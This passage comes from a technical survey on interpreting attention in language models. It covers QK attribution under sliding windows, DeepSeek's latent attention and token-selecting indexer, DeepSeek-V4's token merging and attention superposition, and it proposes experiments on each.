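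In their broader tests of reconstruction quality, McDougall and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. With a window of 1,024, even the last token can attend to the first, so the results don't show whether the autoencoders and transcoders work equally well once the window excludes earlier tokens. They report results by model size and depth, but their main evaluations don't compare local layers with global ones.

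The released autoencoders would allow that comparison. Each layer has one trained on the combined outputs of its attention heads, and Gemma-3-4B has 29 local layers and five global ones. Researchers could run texts of several thousand tokens through the model and check whether the global layers' features carry information from more distant tokens than the local layers' features do. This would show what information each layer moves, but it wouldn't explain why the heads attended to particular tokens.

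No one appears to have published an attribution graph, with or without QK attribution, for a prompt longer than the window of the model's local layers. The easiest model to try this on would be gpt-oss 20B, which has public cross-layer transcoders and a window of only 128 tokens. Researchers could keep the prompt at 600 tokens and place a fact either 50 or 500 tokens before the question. One local head can reach the fact at 50 tokens, but at 500 the model needs either a global head or at least four local hops. If the fact appeared to pass through a particular token in the graphs, researchers could block attention from the question to that token to test whether the model used it as a relay.

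## Latent attention and compressed keys and values in DeepSeek models

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) shrinks the KV cache by storing one small vector, the KV latent, per token in each layer. Every head in the layer rebuilds its own content key and value from this latent. The attention score is still a sum over pairs of features, so QK attribution remains exact. Experiments are harder to interpret because editing the latent changes every head's keys and values at once.

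DeepSeek (2024) describes the design in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The company had already used MLA in DeepSeek-V2, and some of its later models also select which earlier tokens to read.

### From the residual stream to keys and values

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, a residual stream of 7,168 numbers and 128 attention heads per layer. Each layer processes a token as follows:

1. A down-projection matrix turns the residual stream into 512 numbers.
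2. A normalisation step divides these numbers by a measure of their overall size. The result is the KV latent.
3. An up-projection matrix for each head turns the latent into that head's content key, which has 128 numbers.
4. A second up-projection matrix for each head turns the same latent into that head's value, also 128 numbers.
5. A separate matrix turns the residual stream into another 64 numbers, and a rotary embedding rotates them according to the token's position. This is the rotary key, and all 128 heads use the same one.

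The model compresses queries into a separate latent of 1,536 numbers, from which each head gets a content query of 128 numbers and a rotary query of 64. Compressing the queries saves memory during training but doesn't affect the cache.

The cache holds the KV latent and the rotary key, a total of 576 numbers per token in each layer. Ordinary multi-head attention with the same heads would store 32,768. At two bytes per number, the cache for a conversation of 131,072 tokens takes 8.6 gigabytes instead of 488.

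MLA keeps the rotary key separate so that the software can compare each head's query directly with the latent, without rebuilding the keys. As *LIMINAL* (2025) explains, the up-projections for keys and values can be merged into the query and output matrices. A rotation between the query matrix and the key up-projection would prevent this, because the merged matrix would be different at every distance. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues, 2026) lists the restriction on rotary embeddings as a drawback of MLA.

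Software that uses the shortcut doesn't compute per-head keys or values, so interpretability researchers who want to record or edit them need the slower version that does.

### A content term and a position term

The attention score of head h is the sum of two dot products, leaving out a constant divisor:

score_h(i, j) = content_h(i, j) + position_h(i, j)

The content term multiplies the content query by the content key, and the position term multiplies the rotary query by the rotary key.

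To expand the content term into features, write W_D for the down-projection and n_j for the number that the normalisation step divides by. The KV latent at position j is

c_j = W_D x_j / n_j

and the content key is W_UK,h c_j, where W_UK,h is the head's up-projection for keys. The content query has the same form, with matrices W_DQ and W_UQ,h and a denominator m_i. Multiplying the two gives

content_h(i, j) = x_i · (W_DQᵀ W_UQ,hᵀ W_UK,h W_D) x_j / (m_i n_j)

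The expression in brackets is an ordinary QK matrix. If you freeze the two denominators at their values on the prompt, the content term is bilinear in the residual streams, and you can split it into contributions from pairs of features as before.

The model also normalises the residual stream before the layer. This division scales all 512 numbers in the latent by the same factor, but normalising the latent removes that factor, so the division doesn't affect the content term. A feature that W_D maps to zero therefore has no effect on the content keys and values, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the normalisation formula. Without the second normalisation, the feature would still affect them by changing the size of the residual stream.

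The position term is

position_h(i, j) = x_i · (W_DQᵀ W_QR,hᵀ R W_KR) x_j / (m_i r_j)

where W_QR,h and W_KR produce the rotary query and key, and R is the rotation for the distance between the tokens. The rotary key has no normalisation of its own, so the denominator r_j from before the layer remains.

The names of the two terms are slightly misleading. The rotary key is computed from the residual stream, so it depends on what the token is as well as where it is. A pair of features can therefore contribute to both terms. Suppose a pair contributes 1 through the content term and up to 0.6 through the position term, with a rotation of 30 degrees per token:

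| Distance in tokens | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Content term** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Position term** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.6 |
| **Total** | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

MLA is easier to interpret than full rotary embeddings, where the whole contribution varies with distance. In MLA, each feature pair has one weight that stays the same at any distance, apart from the denominators, and another that varies. When DeepSeek extended the model's context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, it adjusted only the rotations in the position term before training the model further.

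The only change to the OV circuit is that the value is W_UV,h c_j, so the matrix describing what a head copies is W_O,h W_UV,h W_D / n_j. With n_j frozen, graph edges and head loadings add up exactly.

### What the compression limits

Compressing 7,168 numbers into a 512-number latent does not reduce what a single head can respond to. The head's content key has 128 numbers, so with or without the latent, its content QK matrix has rank at most 128 and the head can respond to at most 128 independent directions. The latent is also large enough to hold any one head's key and value.

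The new limit applies to the heads jointly. The content keys of all 128 heads total 16,384 numbers, all computed from the same 512-number latent. Two heads with completely unrelated keys and values would fill the latent, because each needs 128 numbers for its key and 128 for its value.

Grouped-query attention also has a joint limit. *TransMLA* (2025) points out that the keys of all query heads together have a rank of at most the number of KV heads times the head size, which makes the design a form of low-rank compression too. The table compares the maximum number of independent directions that a layer can read from the residual stream of an attended token:

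| Model | For keys | For values | For both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary multi-head attention | 7,168 | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 512 | 512 | 1,024 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 576 | 512 | 576 |

DeepSeek-V3's figure for keys includes the 64 numbers of the rotary key. Its limit is close to that of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. However, each query head in Qwen2.5-7B can use only the 128 key numbers of its KV head, which it shares with six other query heads, while each head in DeepSeek-V3 forms its own 128 combinations of all 512 numbers.

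If the down-projection in MLA discards a feature, no head in the layer can use it in a content key or value. In grouped-query attention, one group may discard a feature that another keeps.

Most features probably survive in part and may then overlap with others. Suppose the latent had only two numbers, and three heads each needed a different feature, A, B or C. Three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other. If they are 120 degrees apart and a head's query points along B, each unit of A lowers its score by 0.5. A query at right angles to A would remove this effect, but C would then affect the score as strongly as B, with the opposite sign.

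Real latents have many more dimensions, but the same problem arises with thousands of features. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.012 in 7,168 dimensions and 0.044 in 512. Training can arrange features better than chance, for example by letting features overlap if they rarely occur together. As with shared keys, a QK attribution doesn't show whether an overlap is useful to the head or a side effect of compression.

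O'Neill and colleagues provide some evidence of the joint limit's effect in practice. They trained models of 2.5 billion parameters with 18 heads per layer that differed in attention design. To measure how distinct the heads were, they compared the QK matrices of every pair of heads and converted the similarities into an effective number of different heads, as a share of the total. They then repeated the calculation after subtracting the average QK matrix to remove what all heads have in common.

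| Attention design | Distinct heads | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| Grouped-query, 6 KV heads | 95.4% | 91.7% |
| MLA | 92.7% | 91.6% |
| Multi-query | 86.2% | 91.0% |

Heads in the MLA model were somewhat more alike than those in the multi-head and grouped-query models. After subtraction, MLA and grouped-query attention were nearly equal, so most of the difference between them came from a component that all heads shared. The gap was larger in models with 128 million parameters and six heads per layer, where the figures before subtraction were 95.4% for multi-head attention and 83.9% for MLA.

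These figures cover only where heads attend. Compression may have a greater effect on what they copy, because the value matrices of different heads in OLMo-2-7B stayed nearly at right angles during training, while the key matrices came to overlap. A latent of 512 numbers can hold fully separate values for only four heads of DeepSeek-V3's size. O'Neill and colleagues' measure can't show how the heads adapt to this limit.

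### Features of the residual stream and features of the latent

The simplest way to explain an MLA head is to keep using features of the residual stream. For each feature on the key side, you multiply its decoder vector by W_D to get its contribution to the latent, then multiply the result by the up-projection to get its contribution to a particular head's key. The feature descriptions and the table of pairs work as they do in other models.

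This also suggests a test that needs no prompt, which is to scale the decoder vectors d_f of all features in a layer to the same length and compare the lengths of W_D d_f. Features for which W_D d_f is short barely enter the latent, so the layer's heads can hardly use them, except through the rotary key. Comparing layers would show where in the model each kind of information becomes available to attention.

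Alternatively, researchers could train a sparse autoencoder on the latent itself. It has several advantages:

- One dictionary per layer would cover the content keys and values of all 128 heads.
- The latent is already normalised, so the key side of the content term would need no frozen denominator.
- A dictionary of 100,000 features would need about 100 million parameters, compared with 1.4 billion for the residual stream.

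If two residual stream features have the same direction in the latent, the autoencoder can't separate them. The heads can't either, at least through their content keys and values, so a merged feature may more accurately describe what is available to the heads.

The main drawback is that latent features don't fit directly into an attribution graph. They would need edges from the residual-stream features that produce them, and new error nodes for whatever the latent autoencoder misses. They also leave out the rotary key, which bypasses the latent. Residual-stream features are therefore better for tracing a whole computation, while latent features suit a study of what one layer stores.

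### Why edits to the latent are hard to interpret

With grouped-query attention, editing a shared key affects a few heads and doesn't change their values, but editing the latent in DeepSeek-V3 affects the content keys and values of 128 heads. If the model's answer changes, you can't tell which head caused this, or whether it attended to different tokens or copied different information.

Suppose a head attends to "Sally" with a weight of 0.8, and the value there adds 2 to a target feature per unit of attention. No other position contributes. Removing a name feature from the latent lowers the attention weight to 0.5 and the amount the value adds per unit to 1. The head's effect on the target falls from 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

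This drop of 1.1 can be divided between attention and values in more than one way. *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula for a related design that applies the change in attention to the old values, then applies the new attention to the change in values. Here that formula gives −0.6 for attention and −0.5 for values. Changing the values first gives −0.8 for values and −0.3 for attention. Both calculations are exact, but attention has the larger effect in the first and values have the larger effect in the second.

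It is more informative to run all four combinations:

| | Original value | Edited value |
|---|---|---|
| **Original key** | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| **Edited key** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

To do this, the software computes a head's key from one copy of the latent and its value from another. The other heads use the original latent. Kamath and colleagues made the same kind of edit in their Aunt Sally experiment. Researchers can make this edit in MLA, but only after the up-projection, and they lose the memory savings during the experiment.

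Editing the latent doesn't change the rotary key. If the name feature also contributes to the position term through that key, the heads can still respond to it after the edit, so a weak effect doesn't prove that the feature was unimportant.

Second, the effect of an edit depends on whether it comes before or after the normalisation. Suppose the latent contains feature A with size 1 and feature B with size 3, at right angles. Deleting B before the normalisation makes A's contribution to every head's keys and values about 3.2 times as large, while deleting B afterwards leaves A's contribution unchanged. Deleting a feature from the residual stream happens before the normalisation, so its effect includes this rescaling, which the frozen attribution leaves out.

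### Circuits in a small MLA model

S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained an MLA model with 114 million parameters and looked for known circuits in it. They knew of no earlier study of what happens inside the KV latent. The model has 24 layers, eight heads per layer, a residual stream of 512 numbers and a latent of 128. They trained it on web text, code and mathematics, then on simple children's stories, and tested it on such stories.

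S and colleagues found five induction heads, all in layer 12, while the heads that attend to the previous token were mostly in earlier layers. They suggest that the shared latent favours this arrangement because induction needs keys and values that work together. However, they compared their model only with published results on other models, not with an ordinary multi-head model trained on the same data, so they cannot attribute the clustering to MLA. It could also be an accident of this training run, since they trained only one model.

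The heads were fairly weak. On average, they gave 19 to 25% of their attention to the token that induction predicts, while the best previous-token heads gave more than 94% to their target. The test used ordinary 64-token stories, which may contain few repeated sequences, so repeated random tokens would be a cleaner test.

S and colleagues state in their abstract that the model uses 46% of the latent's capacity. This figure comes from the down-projection matrix, which stretches some directions of the residual stream more than others. They counted how many directions account for 99% of the total squared stretch and found an average of 59 out of 128.

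But a direction that the matrix stretches little can still carry important information. If the matrix stretches one direction ten times as much as another, that direction counts a hundred times as much in this measure. Yet a feature in the weaker direction with ten times the activation would take up just as much of the latent. Measuring the capacity in use therefore requires the activations as well as the weights. *CARE* (2026), a method for converting existing models to MLA, accounts for this by weighting its compression according to the activations.

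The 46% is also weak evidence about DeepSeek-V3, which compresses much more heavily. The small model's latent is a quarter as wide as its residual stream, while DeepSeek-V3's is a fourteenth as wide. The small model's content keys have three times as many numbers as its latent, while DeepSeek-V3's have 32 times as many.

**Content and position.** S and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read properties of a token from the latent and from the residual stream. They obtained these accuracies at layer 12:

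| Property | KV latent | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a character | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Which token it is | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position, in 16 bins | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Next token | 19.7% | 40.1% |

The latent is reported to keep information about entities and discard position. The evidence for the first claim comes from a yes-or-no question about story characters. Most tokens in a story aren't characters, so a classifier that always answered "no" might also score well. The table doesn't give that baseline, and equal accuracy on such an easy question is weak evidence that nothing was lost.

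The latent clearly contains some information about position, though less than the residual stream does. They describe the latent's accuracy for position as near chance, but at 21.7% it is about three and a half times the chance rate of 6.25%. The latent's accuracy is 15.5 percentage points above chance, half of the residual stream's 31.

This affects attribution because any such information can enter the content term. A head could then attend more to tokens near the start of a text through its content key, without using the rotary embedding. To rule this out, you would have to look at the features behind the content term.

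Zheng and colleagues measured more directly what determines the content term. In models of about 450 million parameters, they replaced each token's content key with the average key for that token in other documents and left the queries unchanged. In a version that amounts to ordinary MLA, the averages predicted 42% of the variation in content scores, and the rest depended on context or was noise. The word itself therefore strongly affects these heads' content scores, but a list of the words they attend to would leave more than half of the variation unexplained.

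S and colleagues call layer 15 a "semantic hub" because its latent changed most when they added noise to the first few tokens. They multiplied the change in each latent by the drop in the probability of the correct next token, but that drop is the same for every layer, so it can't distinguish between them. A latent could change a lot without affecting the answer, and S and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are correlational. A causal test would put the original latent back into the noisy run, one layer at a time, and measure how much the probability of the correct token recovers.

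The study's equations also differ from DeepSeek's design by giving every head its own rotary key, whereas DeepSeek-V3 uses one for all heads. The reported memory savings don't settle which version the researchers trained. Compared with eight ordinary heads of 64 numbers, the cache would shrink by 75% with separate rotary keys and by 86% with a shared one, but the paper reports 81%. If the heads do have separate rotary keys, each can combine different information with position, so the division between content and position might differ in a DeepSeek model.

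### How much the rotary key matters

Two comparisons of small models suggest that MLA can't easily do without the position term. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics*, trained 130-million-parameter models. An MLA version with a shared rotary key reached a perplexity of 26.86, about the same as ordinary multi-head attention (26.89). Without any rotary embedding, the perplexity rose to 31.54. Mehta, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Multi-Head Attention for Small Language Models*, also found that rotary embeddings lowered the loss at every level of compression they tried.

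Jha and Reagen also argue that sharing the rotary key lets the model spread its attention computation over more directions, but their evidence is hard to interpret. They analyse W_Q W_Kᵀ for all heads together, which compares the inputs used to compute queries and keys, whereas the attention score depends on W_Qᵀ W_K, computed for each head. They also use the full query and key matrices for the multi-head model, but only part of the up-projections for the version with a shared rotary key. The differences they found may therefore come from comparing different kinds of matrices.

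### Full-size models and converted models

No study of individual heads or circuits in a full-size DeepSeek model appears to exist. Some research on "DeepSeek R1" uses distilled models instead. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), for example, identified induction and retrieval heads in three distilled R1 models. These are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on R1's outputs, so they use grouped-query attention, and results from them are not evidence about MLA.

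Size is one obstacle. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and all but three of its layers replace the MLP with 257 smaller networks, called experts, of which nine process any given token. A full attribution graph would need transcoders for these layers, and with 100,000 features per layer, the transcoders would have about 83 billion parameters in total. QK attribution for a single layer needs only one autoencoder, trained on the residual stream before that layer. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an open MLA model with about 16 billion parameters, would be a more practical place to start.

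Researchers can also convert an existing model to MLA and compare its circuits before and after. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) explains that the conversion can be exact if the model has no rotary embeddings. For example, a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B but no rotary embeddings would have eight KV heads of 128 numbers each, and its latent could hold all the keys and values, 2,048 numbers in total. Every QK and OV matrix would stay the same, and so would every attribution. This conversion saves no memory until the latent is compressed, and any change in the circuits would come from that compression.

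With rotary embeddings, the conversion is only approximate. The main methods handle them differently:

- MHA2MLA, from *Towards Economical Inference* (2025), keeps the rotation on a few pairs of coordinates in each query and key and removes it from the rest. It then compresses the unrotated keys and the values together, using a standard low-rank approximation. *MLAfication* (2026) notes that the model needs further training afterwards to recover from both changes.
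- *TransMLA* first mixes the KV heads so that most of the information about position ends up in one of them. It mixes only coordinates that rotate at the same speed, so this step doesn't disturb the rotary embedding. It then removes the rotation from the other heads, which introduces the error.

An advantage of conversion over training two models separately is that the query heads stay in place, so head 8 of layer 19 in the original corresponds to the same head in the converted model. A researcher could trace a behaviour such as induction in the original, then again after removing the rotations, after compressing the keys and values, and after the recovery training. A copy of the original given the same extra training would serve as a control. If a circuit survived the removal of the rotations but not the compression, the joint limit on keys and values would be the likely reason.

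A converted model inherits its organisation from the original, so testing whether MLA causes induction heads to form in one layer requires models trained from scratch. Zheng and colleagues trained multi-head, grouped-query and MLA models of about 450 million parameters on the same amount of data. The MLA model and the grouped-query model with three KV heads reached the same loss, but the MLA model scored 56.9% on retrieval tasks and the grouped-query model 42.9%. Tracing the heads behind these retrieval scores would be a good first comparison. Testing the claim about induction heads would also require several training runs of each design.

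## Attention that selects or merges earlier tokens

Latent attention stores less for each token, but every head still attends to all earlier tokens. The later DeepSeek-V3.2 selects a subset of earlier tokens for its heads to attend to, and DeepSeek-V4 also merges neighbouring tokens into shared cache entries. A graph with frozen attention stays exact for both models. But to explain why a head attended where it did, you also need to know how a token was selected and how much it contributed to a merged entry.

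No study appears to have traced token selection or merged entries back to features, so the consequences for attribution described here follow from DeepSeek's published formulas and have not been tested.

### How the indexer selects tokens

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which adds a small component called the lightning indexer to each layer. The indexer has its own queries and keys. For a token at position *i*, it gives each token *j* up to that position an index score:

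index(i, j) = sum over indexer heads m of w_m(i) × ReLU(q_m(i) · k(j))

The ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each indexer head has its own query q_m and weight w_m, which come from the residual stream at position *i*. The indexer heads all share one key per token.

The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest index scores, and all its attention heads attend only to those. In a context of 131,072 tokens, that is 1.6% of the tokens. The softmax runs over only the selected tokens, so every other token has an attention weight of exactly zero (*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, 2026). This selection is meant for speed, whereas some researchers train models towards sparse attention to make them easier to interpret.

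DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model in two stages. It first froze the model and trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps, to match the layer's attention summed over all heads. It then turned selection on and trained everything for another 15,000 steps. In this stage the indexer still learned to match attention, but only among the selected tokens, while the rest of the model learned to predict the next token. No training signal passed from the indexer back into the residual stream, so training did not directly push the model to develop features that get a token selected, and the indexer has to rely on features that exist for other reasons.

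Because the indexer imitates the sum over heads, a token that only one head attends to can rank below tokens that many heads attend to. Suppose a layer has 128 heads, as in DeepSeek-V3, and one of them gives a token 1/16 of its attention while the others give it none. The token then receives 1/2,048 of the layer's total attention. At most 2,048 tokens can have that much, so an indexer that ranked tokens perfectly would keep it. If the head gave the token less than 1/16, even a perfect ranking might leave it out.

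### A hard cut-off with four tokens

An unselected token has no edge through the layer's heads in a frozen graph, just like a token outside a sliding window. But the selection depends on content, so changing a feature can change which tokens the heads can attend to.

Suppose there are four earlier tokens and the layer keeps two:

| Token | Index score | Attention score | Attention weight | Weight after adding 0.15 to C's index score |
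|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 3.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 2.9 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.8 |
| D | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The layer selects A and B. C has the highest attention score and would get 57% of the attention without the cut-off, but the head can't attend to it. A feature that adds 0.05 to C's index score has no effect. If it adds 0.15, C replaces B and gets 80% of the attention. Adding more than that has no further effect.

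The slope is therefore zero on both sides of the jump. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), which describes a model with the same kind of indexer, notes that top-k selection passes no gradients. A gradient-based method would attribute nothing to the indexer, even when the indexer determined the outcome.

Removing features one at a time can also miss the cause of a selection. Suppose C has an index score of 4.5 and two of its features contribute 1 each. Removing either one leaves C at 3.5, still above B, but removing both lowers it to 2.5, and C is no longer selected.

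C may also be absent because of another token's score. In the table, lowering B's index score by 0.15 has the same effect as raising C's. Explaining the gap between a token's index score and the cut-off score is therefore more useful than explaining the token's score alone.

QK attribution can be extended to these scores. On a given prompt, you know which indexer heads have a positive dot product, so you can drop the others and freeze the weights w_m. As before, you also fix any rotations and denominators. What remains is

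index(i, j) = sum over active indexer heads m of w_m × x_i · (W_IQ,mᵀ W_IK) x_j

where W_IQ,m and W_IK are the indexer's query and key matrices. This is bilinear, so contributions from pairs of features add up to the index score. Freezing w_m leaves out one effect, which is that a query feature can also change how much each indexer head counts.

To test an explanation, you could run each intervention twice, once with the original selected set and once letting the indexer select again. Suppose you delete a feature that adds 0.15 to B's index score and affects nothing else. Nothing changes if the set is held fixed, but C replaces B if the indexer selects again. The difference between the two runs is the effect of selection.

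You could also force an excluded token into the set and see whether the answer changes. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) made a related intervention on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, restricting its indexer to a declared part of the context. Accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 79.1% for the unmodified model. Declaring the relevant part may itself help the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction.

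### How often the cut-off is likely to matter

The four-token example is an extreme case because the indexer excludes the token with the highest attention score. An indexer that imitates attention well should mostly exclude tokens that would have received little attention.

*Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) estimated how much accuracy a model loses when earlier tokens are selected ideally. Each query in Qwen-3.8-27B could attend only to the attention sink, a recent window and the *k* other tokens with the highest true attention. With 128,000 tokens of context, the model kept 98% of its accuracy on RULER, a set of long-context tests, when *k* was as low as 512. It could still find a single hidden fact when *k* was 16. As *k* decreased, accuracy fell first on two tasks with several similar facts and on one that involves finding the most common words. Excluded tokens are most likely to matter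 on tasks like these, and a real indexer can only approximate the ideal selection.

*LISA* (2026) plotted an indexer's top 256 tokens for two randomly chosen examples. Most were recent, and the rest included punctuation and attention sinks. The paper calls these examples illustrative, and they don't show which features raised the index scores.

Selections change little from layer to layer. In *IndexCache*, Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers of a 47-layer model with 30 billion parameters shared 70 to 100% of their selected tokens. They could remove three quarters of the indexers and have those layers reuse an earlier layer's selection, with almost no loss of quality. The choice of which indexers to remove mattered because some layers, especially early ones, were much more sensitive to losing theirs.

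*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports similar results for DeepSeek-V3.2. Keeping only a quarter of the indexers lowered scores on three long-context benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.6 points, all within the margin of error. Keeping only one in 32 lowered the score on one of those benchmarks, LongBench v2, by 29.8 points. A single explanation of why certain tokens are selected might therefore cover several neighbouring layers, but not the whole model.

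Selections also persist from one generated token to the next. *SPIN* (2026) compared several ways to predict index scores in DeepSeek-V4, and the same layer's scores at previous generated tokens worked best. This suggests that index scores depend heavily on the earlier tokens themselves, or on query features that change slowly. If so, the query-side bias may account for much of an index score.

### How DeepSeek-V4 merges tokens

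*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) confirms that these models combine several tokens into one cached entry before attention. They alternate two kinds of layer:

- Compressed Sparse Attention stores one entry for every four tokens. An indexer then selects 512 entries in the smaller model, V4-Flash, and 1,024 in V4-Pro.
- Heavily Compressed Attention stores one entry for every 128 tokens, and the heads attend to all the entries.

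Both kinds of layer also let the heads attend to the last 128 tokens, which are not merged, and both have learned sinks. Each entry is a vector of 512 numbers that every head in the layer uses as both key and value.

A layer builds an entry as follows:

1. One matrix turns the residual stream at each token into 512 numbers.
2. Another matrix turns it into 512 merging scores, to which the layer adds a learned bias for the token's place in the block.
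3. For each of the 512 coordinates separately, a softmax over the tokens turns the merging scores into merging weights that sum to one.
4. The entry is the weighted sum of the vectors from step 1.

Writing s_j for the merging weights of token *j* and ⊙ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate, the result is

entry = sum over j of s_j ⊙ (W_KV x_j)

In Compressed Sparse Attention, each entry combines eight tokens, its own four and the four before them, so each token contributes to two entries. The method uses different matrices for the two groups.

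### Splitting an entry between its tokens

An edge through a merged entry no longer ends at a single token. If you freeze the merging weights, however, the entry is a linear function of the residual streams, and you can divide the edge between the tokens exactly. For one head and one entry, the edge from a source feature at token *j* is

A(s→t) = a_s × α × (e_t · W_O (s_j ⊙ W_KV d_s)) / n

where α is the head's attention weight on the entry, and n is the denominator from a normalisation step applied to the entry. If the token contributes to several entries, you add up the terms. A recent token may also have an unmerged copy in the window, which adds another term.

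The OV weight now depends on the prompt through s_j. It also depends partly on distance, because the model applies rotary embeddings to 64 of the 512 coordinates in both the entries and the attention output.

Suppose an entry merges just two tokens, "Sally" and "smiled", and has two coordinates:

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| **"Sally"** | 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
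| **"smiled"** | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 4 × 0.75 = 3 |
| **Entry** | 1.75 | 3.25 |

In each cell, the first number comes from the token and the second is its merging weight. For a head whose output matrix reads only the first coordinate, 86% of what it copies comes from "Sally". For a head that reads only the second, 92% comes from "smiled". Both heads may attend to the entry equally strongly, so their attention patterns don't show which token either one used.

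The attention score splits in the same way, into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query and one at a merged token. Merging doesn't reduce the number of pairs, because each merged entry combines the features of all its tokens.

### Explaining the merging weights

The merging weights need a separate explanation. They are simpler than attention weights in that a merging score is a linear function of one token's residual stream, so it splits into contributions from single features instead of pairs of features. But each token has 512 merging scores per entry, and each matters only relative to the scores of the other tokens in that entry.

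Merging weights don't depend on the query, so if "Sally" gets low weights, a later question about Sally can't raise them. A head would then have to get the name from another entry, another layer or a later token that had already copied it.

Freezing the merging weights leaves out the competition between tokens. In the example, "Sally" has a weight of 0.75 in the first coordinate. Suppose deleting a name feature lowers the merging score of "Sally" until both tokens have a weight of 0.5. The weight of "smiled" then rises from 0.25 to 0.5, which doubles its contribution even though the token itself hasn't changed. To separate this effect from the loss of the feature's own contribution, you could again run the intervention twice, once with the merging weights fixed and once with the model recomputing them.

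In V4, the indexer also uses merged keys, which it builds separately from the entries using different merging weights. A token could therefore contribute most of an entry's indexer key but little of the entry itself. So even if the indexer selected an entry because of "Sally", the heads may not have copied information from "Sally".

V4 also replaces the single residual stream with four parallel streams. It mixes them using coefficients that depend on the input, so an attribution graph would have to freeze those coefficients too.

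### Shared entries in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) simplifies merging but shares more between layers. The model no longer uses Heavily Compressed Attention. Of its 40 layers, the first two use only a sliding window, the next 18 merge pairs of tokens, and the last 20 select from unmerged tokens.

Only eight of the 38 layers with global attention run an indexer, and the others reuse the most recent selection. This means fewer selections to explain, but a layer's selection may have been computed from an earlier layer's features.

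The last 20 layers have a second cut-off. The first of these layers ranks blocks of eight tokens by the highest index score in each block and keeps up to 2,048 blocks, or 16,384 tokens. Later layers can select only from these tokens. A token may therefore be unavailable because of index scores computed several layers earlier, or available only because another token in its block had a high score.

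All 20 layers also share one set of global keys and values, which the model computes from the residual stream after layer 20, so features that later layers write at a distant token can't reach the current token through global attention. The model skips those layers for most of the prompt, so a graph would have no nodes for them at those tokens. This makes the graph smaller, but editing a single shared entry can affect every head in 20 layers.

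### Prompt lengths for a first test

Selection has no effect until there are more entries than the layer keeps:

| Model and layers | Tokens per entry | Entries selected | Prompt length above which selection matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 2,048 | 2,048 tokens |
| V4-Flash, Compressed Sparse Attention | 4 | 512 | about 2,048 |
| V4-Pro, Compressed Sparse Attention | 4 | 1,024 | about 4,096 |
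| V4.1-Flash, layers 3 to 20 | 2 | 512 | about 1,024 |
| V4.1-Flash, layers 21 to 40 | 1 | 512 | 512 |

Graphs of 64-token prompts would therefore not show selection in any of these models. They would include some merged entries from V4's Compressed Sparse Attention layers but none from its Heavily Compressed Attention layers, which need a complete block of 128 tokens to form an entry.

A smaller model would be an easier place to start. *Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026) trained indexers for four Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and kept the original weights frozen. The smallest is a version of Llama-3.2 1B, which has public transcoders. Researchers could set *k* to 16 on a 64-token prompt, trace the same answer with and without selection, and check whether the feature pairs that contribute to the index scores predict which tokens enter or leave the selected set.

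## Replacing the attention layer with interpretable parts

QK attribution explains why a head attended to a particular token, which is useful only if heads are sensible units to explain. Neurons turned out not to be, so attribution graphs replace MLPs with transcoders. Several groups have similarly tried to replace attention layers with parts that each do one describable thing. These replacements differ mainly in whether they keep the original heads' attention patterns or learn new ones.

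### Attention superposition

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a model has more attention behaviours than heads, so it spreads one behaviour over several heads and packs several behaviours into one head. If this is true, explanations of single heads can mislead. Suppose two heads each give half of their attention to the token "Sally" and write these amounts in the directions of two features:

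| | "say Sally" | "end of sentence" |
|---|---|---|
| **Head 1** | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| **Head 2** | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.5 × −2 = −1 |
| **Whole layer** | 2 | 0 |

If you studied only head 1, you would conclude that it copies two things, but the layer as a whole copies only one. The head's attention scores would also be hard to read, because they could include feature pairs that serve another of its behaviours. With two heads, you can spot the cancellation by comparing head loadings, but in a layer with 128 heads, dozens might contribute to the cancellation.

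*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists several signs of attention superposition. For example, heads known for turning "Monday" into "Tuesday" also handle acronyms and copying, and an earlier attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2 failed for more than 90% of them.

But a head can have several behaviours without superposition, as Luger and colleagues point out. It can write the outputs of unrelated behaviours in different directions, so later layers can distinguish them from that head's output alone, whereas a neuron writes in only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart.

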